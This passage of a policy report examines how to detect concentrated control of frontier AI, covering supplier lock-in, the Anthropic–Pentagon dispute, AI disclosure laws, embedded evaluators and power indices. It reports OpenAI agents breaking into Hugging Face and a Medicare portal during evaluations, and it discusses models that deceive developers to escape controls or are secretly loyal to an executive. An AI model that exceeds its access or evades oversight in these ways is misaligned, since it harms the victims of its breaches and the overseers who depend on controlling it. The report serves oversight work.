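Dependence can build up through sensible decisions. A tax office might use a model to summarise letters, then connect it to its records, then redesign its procedures around it and stop replacing the clerks who retire. Each step saves money and makes it harder to leave the supplier. If the supplier later raises its price or changes what the model will do, the office may have to accept the new terms.

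An agency that relies on one system for advice may use that system to decide whether to keep it. Relying on a supplier for security can also be hard to undo. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic now offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds software flaws, to vetted US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used an earlier version to review eight live systems in 12 days, work that the firm says used to take a larger team months. If that larger team disbands, it becomes difficult to return to the old way of working, although people still have to confirm the flaws and approve repairs, which preserves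 some of the necessary skills.

Rivals can depend on each other too. SpaceX owns a coding tool that offers OpenAI's models alongside its own, and it rents compute to Anthropic. A rival that needs the leader's models or chips has a reason not to challenge the leader too hard, but if the leader also needs something from the rival, the dependence restrains both.

### A test for dependence

The procedure below is based on business-continuity planning, which organisations use to prepare for fires and power cuts. Applying it to concentrated control is a suggestion, not an established method.

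1. List the critical uses, meaning those whose failure would quickly stop payments, expose a network or halt an operation.
2. For each use, identify the supplier and the supplier's supplier, including the underlying model and the cloud it runs on.
3. Estimate how long replacement would take and what it would cost, preferably by moving some of the work and comparing the results.
4. Work out what would happen if access ended tomorrow.

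Something close to the fourth step happened in June 2026. The US Department of Commerce placed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The department later lifted the restrictions. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) said that teams that had planned for suddenly losing a model barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

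A simple sum gives the length of the disruption:

days without a working system = days to replace it − days of notice − days staff can cope by hand

Suppose a benefits office needs 120 days to replace its system, has a contract that guarantees 30 days' notice, and can process claims by hand for 10 days. It would be unable to process claims for 80 days, or 110 if access ended without notice. If this gap is zero or less, the office can change suppliers without interrupting claims. Keeping a second system in regular use is the surest way to close the gap, because it cuts the replacement time almost to zero.

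The second step can uncover dependence that a list of contracts hides. In this invented example, an agency buys from three vendors.

| Vendor | Share of the agency's AI work | Underlying model | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Model X | Cloud 1 |
| B | 35% | Model X | Cloud 2 |
| C | 25% | Model Y | Cloud 1 |

The agency has three contracts but only two independent suppliers of models. If the developer of Model X withdraws it, vendors A and B fail together and 75% of the work stops. The HHI is 3,450 by vendor and 6,250 by model. A failure at Cloud 1 would stop a different 65% of the work, so the agency has to repeat the count for each layer.

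Contract ceilings can understate a government's dependence on one supplier. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Measured by those ceilings, the HHI was 2,500, the lowest possible for four suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying it had been "solely reliant on one model". If that was true of its classified work, the HHI there was 10,000.

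Some rules already require part of this test. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave those that support critical functions. In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025 told agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, but it exempted national security systems. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). That purchasing policy does not guarantee that a second model could take over a particular task.

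Evidence about private companies is thinner. ITPro cites a poll of 500 US executives in which 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. The pollster, Zapier, sells automation software. The answers are also only impressions, as few of the executives are likely to have tested how their company would run without the vendor.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

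Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified US government networks. It refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded "all lawful use", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On 27 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

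The department took longer than six months to stop using Anthropic's products. It had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows by mid-June, and Michael put the figure at about 90% on 10 September. The department did not say it had stopped until 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said that the department was still using Claude a week earlier, including in military operations against Iran.

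Accounts conflict on how hard the move was. Michael said in September that all the work on Maven, the military data platform run by the contractor Palantir, had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude had remained embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play". *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hindered operations, though Palantir has an interest in saying so. The 220 days are a rough guide to replacement time, because some of the delay may have been due to reluctance.

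Replacing a model also doesn't show whether an agency's staff can work as well as before. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which didn't allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is little evidence about the models themselves. It suggests that step three should measure the work staff complete with the whole system, including the tools and connections around the model.

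Anthropic's leverage came from its ability to decide what Claude would refuse. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave the court evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would breach its terms. The Department of War feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

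As a customer, the government had little leverage over Anthropic, because contracts with its agencies bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue. But it could bar Anthropic from other companies' defence work, and its June export order caused a shutdown that affected even customers unconnected to defence. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Anthropic later claimed that it had lost billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) stresses that this figure is the company's own. Even so, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

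The courts have not settled how far the government may go in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a California judge set aside one designation because the law behind it required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,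 2026).

Each side could walk away, which is mildly reassuring for anyone watching for entrenchment. But the department could do so only because several rivals had models good enough to replace Claude. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, the same order might have left the military with much worse tools during a war.

Having several suppliers protects a government from any one company, but it also makes a company's refusal less effective, because the government can turn to a competitor with fewer scruples. If the danger is that a small group of officials will use AI without restraint, Anthropic was one of the parties able to object. It therefore makes sense to record which suppliers refuse a use, on what grounds, and whether they keep their contracts.

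### Purchases and cut-offs

Dependence can change suddenly when one company buys another or withdraws its product. The table lists some events from 2026 and their outcomes as of early December.

| Date | Event | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic disables two models after a US export order | The government lifted the order and access returned |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool | SpaceX renamed it Grok Build |
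| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice that it will stop supplying Cursor on 12 November | OpenAI extended access, then reversed its decision on 2 December |
| 3 September | Nvidia confirms its purchase of Hugging Face | Nvidia promised to keep the platform open |

Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, according to The Next Web. Developers use the platform to share open-weight models, so owning it would give the dominant chip maker influence over access to the models outsiders can fall back on. Competition authorities can review such purchases, but a monitor also needs to track the effects afterwards, such as whether models tuned for other companies' chips become harder to find.

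The Cursor case shows why a log should include contract terms. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control. SpaceX's purchase therefore gave OpenAI a right to cancel that it might not otherwise have had. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies. It gave the maximum notice in the contract, which came to 76 days. That would have been too short for a customer that needed 220 days to switch, as the Department of War did.

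OpenAI also sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". Both explanations could be true. IDC adds that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

Cursor seemed well placed to manage without OpenAI. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. He had a strong incentive to give a low figure, and a share of traffic can understate dependence if customers save one supplier's model for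 their hardest problems.

The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the December deal widened access to include OpenAI's Astra models, in return for stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has explained the terms in detail. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by TechCrunch: OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its own share listing, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. If so, each company needed the other. An entry that stopped at the August notice would have recorded an exclusion that never took place, although the threat may have won OpenAI better terms.

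### Lobbying, campaign money and staff

A supplier can also gain influence over the officials who write its rules and sign its contracts. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, spent about $24 million in 2024.

Campaign money is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

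These figures show how much companies and their executives spend, but not what they get for it. Anthropic made its donation in the same month that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Disclosures also miss much of the contact that matters. Mint mentions that Amodei had dinner with Trump in the autumn, and lobbying totals would not include what they discussed. When AI companies fund opposing sides, their spending may even be a sign that politics is still competitive. Spending followed by a favour that only one company can use, such as an exemption or a contract awarded without competition, would be more worrying.

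People move between companies and government as well. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025. Sankar, who said the Pentagon's switch was painless, has held a commission in the Army Reserve since June 2025 while remaining at Palantir. Such moves bring governments expertise they badly need, but they become a problem if most of the officials able to judge a supplier used to work there or hope to. For each agency, a monitor could count how many of the people who buy or oversee AI have worked for its main supplier in the past five years.

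### Why a large market share is weak evidence

A product can be widely used even if its customers could easily give it up. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Anyone who treated a 50% share as a sign of entrenchment would have raised a false alarm about OpenAI in 2023.

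High revenue can also hide a company's own dependence on others. According to ITPro's summary of Anthropic's share prospectus, 47% of the company's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, which also supply much of its compute. Two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue that year. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, but 48% of sales still went through cloud companies. Anthropic therefore became less exposed to losing any single customer but remained dependent on its cloud partners to sell its products.

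How customers respond to higher prices or stricter terms is a better sign of dependence than either figure. If they leave, they were not very dependent on the supplier. If they stay even though a rival offers a comparable model for less, switching costs are probably the reason.

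## Obtaining and checking information that companies do not publish

Many of the most useful early indicators are hidden from outsiders. Customers can see what a supplier charges, but not how much compute it keeps for its own research agents, or whether its chief executive still needs anyone's permission to use those agents. Someone in or near the company has to disclose this information, voluntarily or because a law requires it, and someone else has to check that it is accurate.

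### Who can see what

The following table sorts the indicators by who can observe them. The sorting is an illustration, not an established scheme.

| Who can see | What they can see | How the channel fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Data-centre sites, released models, charters, share filings | The company publishes less, or later | A figure that used to appear is missing |
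| Chip makers, cloud hosts, power companies | Orders, leases, electricity use | Contracts forbid disclosure, or the supplier has a stake in the developer | The supplier's accounts don't fit the developer's statements |
| Auditors and evaluators | Unreleased models, internal logs, automation of research | The company limits access or redacts findings | Auditors list what they could not examine, or the company replaces them |
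| Employees | Exemptions from rules, hidden projects, lapsed approvals | Staff fear dismissal, or too few of them know | Nobody uses the reporting channel, or informed staff leave without explanation |
| The leadership only | Intentions, private agreements | Nobody else knows what to ask | Events contradict earlier assurances |

Suppliers are probably an underused source of information. A cloud host knows how many chips a developer rents, and a power company knows how much electricity a site draws, long before either figure appears in published accounts. Neither can usually tell whether the chips are serving customers or running research agents. Suppliers that also invest in a developer may have a reason to keep quiet. Amazon and Google, for example, both host Anthropic's models and invest in the company.

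Chan and colleagues consider four of their metrics promising for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the capital share of research spending. Of these, American state laws so far cover only some attempts at subversion. A company must report when a model deceives it to escape controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

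### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have adopted similarly worded laws. The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers some internal use of AI models. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that such a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

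But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that loyally serves a chief executive need not do any of these things. A company could therefore double its lead and remove all of its board's vetoes without having anything to report in the summary.

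The summaries on internal use are also secret. California exempts them from its public records law and limits access to officials who need to know. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government, but the law gives no such permission for the summaries. New York officials may share such summaries with other government bodies.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, directly requires one disclosure about control. Under the final text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes.

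Two gaps weaken this requirement. First, the threshold rises to 50% for publicly traded companies, so Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, may have nobody to name, although federal securities rules require holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves. Second, ownership can differ from voting power. A founder who held 4% of a private company's shares, with ten votes each, would have about 29% of the votes if all other shares had one vote each, but would fall below the threshold if officials count shares.

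New York can ask companies for more information without passing a new law. The New York State Senate gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office might ask how a company divides its compute, though the company could object that the law is about safety. Federal legislation could also override state laws. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal approach.

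The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds an annual independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors get unredacted versions of the company's published documents. They must also assess its internal controls in detail, including whether it has named and empowered senior staff to carry them out. Of these state audits, this one comes closest to checking who can refuse an order. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027 and the audits a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

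The audit mainly tests whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve such frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies reserve discretion over major actions with phrases such as "may consider", so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company followed its framework even if the framework required almost nothing.

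### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers to request information. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Act itself also requires providers to document the compute and energy used to train a model and to hand over this documentation on request. Because these records describe resources, they are relevant to control, even though legislators wanted them for safety.

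Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and further information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, using the source code if necessary. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission made information requests in 2026, but outsiders learn little from the replies because of confidentiality rules. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research may fall outside them.

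| Law | Reports on internal use | Deadline for serious incidents | Facts about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Every three months, on catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | None directly |
| New York RAISE Act | Every three months, on catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one occurred | Large owners of private companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every three months, on catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one occurred | Internal controls and the staff responsible for them |
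| EU AI Act and code | Limited for models kept off the market | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Compute and energy used in training |

### Competition authorities

Competition authorities study how companies influence one another, so they can ask about control directly. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) had rights to share in the revenue of the developers (Anthropic and OpenAI) and to be consulted on some decisions. The developers also had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. None of the state safety laws requires a company to disclose such terms.

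On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Press reports say the inquiry is about AI safety, so it may not address internal power. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says it covers the whole industry, so the FTC could put the same questions to every developer, for example about the ratio of internal to external inference, and compare the answers.

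Official inquiries are slow and vulnerable to political influence. The partnership study took almost a year, and what an authority collects usually stays confidential until it brings a case or publishes a report. An administration that favours a company can also let an inquiry lapse, and the only outward sign might be a long period without announcements.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

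Ten days later Anthropic announced considerably better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Such redactions can remove substantial information, as METR's November report showed.

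The six METR researchers with employee-level access to Anthropic also have a great deal to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. That seems right, given how many AI agents work inside Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Tips from staff could help the team choose where to look.

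OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

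For detecting concentration of control, what an evaluator is asked to examine matters as much as what it can access. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might be doing exactly what that executive intended, so an audit for secret loyalties has to test for something different. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, and could more easily extend to who may direct the research agents.

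METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to judge whether Anthropic's automation is pulling ahead of OpenAI's or is only better documented. However, one proposal in the October talks would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the comparison between companies that is most needed for monitoring concentration.

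The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit that funds its own work.

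### The White House accord and transparency indices

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside review, which carries no legal penalty. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but that funding, access and reporting lines remain unsettled. OpenAI said its November agreements fulfil the accord, a claim thezvi considers plausible. A company can apparently satisfy the accord without giving anyone employee-level access.

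Transparency indices put some pressure on companies by ranking them by how much they disclose. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to about 40. Companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. The researchers had changed some of the criteria, so not all of the fall reflects growing secrecy. An index can show that a company has stopped publishing a figure, but a high score doesn't establish that the published figures are true.

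### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the only people outside the leadership who could notice an exemption or a hidden project. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, to their managers, or to covered colleagues with the authority to investigate. The company must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

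An engineer who discovers that a third of the company's compute serves a project only executives know about is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting illegal activity, but quietly concentrating control may not be illegal. The bill's protection also does not extend to contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

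The law's list of protected recipients also omits outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would weaken evaluators' access even if their contracts did not change.

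From January 2027, California's Attorney General will publish anonymised totals of employees' reports each year. A low total could mean that little is wrong or that employees are afraid to report problems. Private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help show which is true.

### How long disclosure took in two cases

Two incidents in 2026 show how quickly information about an AI company's systems reaches outsiders. Both involved actions by AI agents rather than an attempt by anyone to gain control.

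OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. METR established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct events in detail within weeks if a company gives them the records. But the first public warning came from the victim, and when power shifts inside a company, there is no victim with its own logs to give that warning.

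In the other case, the report took longer. OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI reported this to Australia 84 days later, on 10 September. A frontier that gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index gains about three points in that time.

Tighter legal deadlines might not have shortened the wait. The deadlines in the state laws run from when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so a company that isn't looking for incidents can take months to report one without breaking the law. A breach of this kind might not even count as a critical safety incident, since most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

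Regular reports can be slower still. The longest time a change can go unnoticed is

longest delay = time between reports + time to prepare a report + time to publish it

If an annual audit takes two months and the company uses the 30 days Illinois allows for publication, a change made just after one audit could stay unpublished for about 15 months. In that time a company could lose several of the people whose consent its chief executive needs. A monitor should therefore prefer rules that require a report whenever something important changes, as New York's ownership statement does.

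### Concealment and cross-checking

Leaders can hide a growing concentration of control without lying. They can leave a decision unrecorded, move work to a unit that a rule doesn't cover, or answer only the exact question they were asked. Required disclosures offer weak protection against this because the company writes them. Records that others keep for their own purposes are much harder for the company to control. For example, power companies measure electricity use for billing, and chip makers count shipments for their shareholders.

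An invented example shows how such records can be combined. A company reports that it uses 1 million H100-equivalents, but the power capacity of its sites suggests 1.3 million. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure is between about 930,000 and 1.8 million, so the company may be telling the truth. Shipment records suggest that it received between 1.25 and 1.4 million, and an engineer describes a large cluster that is not on any list the company has provided. Together, this evidence justifies a formal demand for the company's inventory and leases. It does not prove concealment, because the company might have chips in storage or have leased some to others.

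Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they can be wrong independently. Suppose each of three sources has a one-in-five chance of wrongly showing a gap. If they are independent, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 125 (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three rely on the same analyst's estimate of Nvidia's sales, the chance remains one in five. Staff accounts need the same care, since several employees may be repeating one rumour.

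Physical evidence also can't show who gives the orders. To detect an executive redirecting compute to a private project, an evaluator would have to compare engineers' accounts with records of who used which chips and with what the board was told. SB 53 helps a little. A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction where it safely can, and must keep the original for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could later check whether the justification was honest.

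A company's refusal to allow a check is weak evidence on its own, because the company may be protecting trade secrets. A refusal is more informative if every developer receives the same request and only one refuses, or if a company withdraws access it used to give while its lead is growing.

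## Combining the indicators and setting warning levels

Once a monitor has reliable readings, it has to decide when they amount to a warning. One company's share of compute might be rising while its capability lead shrinks and its chief executive gains the power to dismiss the head of security. People who fear the company will interpret that combination differently from people who admire it, so it helps to set the rules for issuing a warning before the readings come in.

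### Three ways to combine the readings

A composite index merges the indicators into one score per company, while a dashboard shows them side by side without a total. Alternatively, the monitor can set a warning level for each of a few indicators and require an investigation whenever any of them exceeds its level.

A single score is easy to publish and track over time, but a fall in one indicator can cancel out a rise in another. In this invented example, each indicator runs from 0 to 100, higher figures mean more concentrated control, and the index is the average.

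| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 60 | 45 |
| Capability lead | 50 | 40 |
| Automated research | 50 | 50 |
| Loss of internal vetoes | 30 | 90 |
| Customers' dependence | 60 | 25 |
| **Composite index** | **50** | **50** |

The index doesn't change, even though most of the people who could overrule the chief executive have lost that power. A heavier weight on vetoes would fix the problem in this example, but nobody knows the right weights, because no AI company has yet entrenched its control.

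A dashboard would show the jump in lost vetoes. But it leaves interpretation to its readers, and an official who would rather not act can point to the three indicators that improved. A dashboard with more indicators also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent indicators each give a false alarm one year in 20, at least one will do so in 64% of years.

Fixed warning levels leave less room for excuses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends such triggers for government planning. For example, planners who expect slow progress would have to revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. These triggers concern the arrival of powerful AI rather than control over it. The paper also favors several imperfect signals over one definitive measure, and warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative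 AI arrived in the late 2020s. It discloses that language models drafted most of the text and that its human researchers checked it.

Any fixed warning level is partly arbitrary, since a company with 31% of compute is hardly more dangerous than one with 29%. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, and stresses the need to ask why concentration rose. A reading above the warning level should therefore start an inquiry without deciding its result.

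The most practical design is probably a dashboard with fixed warning levels for its few most important indicators. A composite score for the public could accompany it, as long as nobody treats a steady score as reassurance.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite measure of how AI shifts power between groups in society. Its subject is broader than control of frontier AI, and it aims to track disparities in general rather than warn of entrenchment by one company. But it is a detailed attempt to specify what such a measure should contain.

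The index would use the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense is always between two actors, so the index would describe each pair separately, along six dimensions. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to an example pair, an AI developer and a government agency.

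| Dimension | Meaning | Kim and colleagues' example | Possible indicator for a developer's power over an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | A technology company's data and money | The developer's share of compute |
| Means | How A uses them to influence B | A government passes laws | Contract terms that let the developer withdraw a model |
| Scope | The parts of B's behaviour A can affect | A citizen's political beliefs and emotions | The agency's critical uses of the model |
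| Degree | How far A changes the chance that B acts in a certain way | How far technology firms adopt academics' research priorities | How often the agency accepts new terms it had opposed |
| Cost to A | What influencing B costs A | None | Revenue the developer would lose if the agency left |
| Cost to B | What complying or refusing costs B | None | Days the agency would spend without a working system |

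Kim and colleagues also mention a seventh dimension, domain, which is the number or importance of the actors subject to A's power. The index would cover domain by counting A's relationships. Kim and colleagues describe the cost to B as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. The cost of refusing is more useful for detecting entrenchment because it rises as customers become unable to leave.

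The proposed index starts with four groups of actors:

- Academia trains AI researchers, evaluates systems and shapes scientific priorities.
- Civil society, which includes the general public and campaign groups, supplies data, audits systems and takes companies to court.
- The technology sector has money, data, compute, expertise and the most capable models, and it funds much academic research.
- Governments regulate AI, buy it and set standards for it.

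Kim and colleagues judge that the largest disparities are emerging between the technology sector and everyone else. They acknowledge that each group contains very different members, and suggest that a final version might divide the technology sector into about ten separate actors. This division is essential for detecting concentrated control, because one company could absorb all its rivals without changing an index that treats the whole sector as a single actor.

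Experts would choose the indicators through a Delphi process, answering questions anonymously over several rounds. Organisers would recruit people from all four groups, first through their own contacts and those contacts' suggestions, then through open calls and searches for missing viewpoints. In the first round, the experts would consider whether the idea is feasible at all. In later rounds, they would decide which actors to cover, which indicators to use, how to handle missing data and who should publish the results. After each round, the organisers would summarise the answers, and the experts could revise theirs until the answers stabilised. Anonymity matters because some participants would have power over others, and a campaigner might defer to an executive or a professor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, itself a Delphi study, shows that organisers can run such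 a process on AI with a large group of experts.

To build the index, Kim and colleagues plan to follow ten steps from a handbook by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC):

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put the indicators on a common scale.
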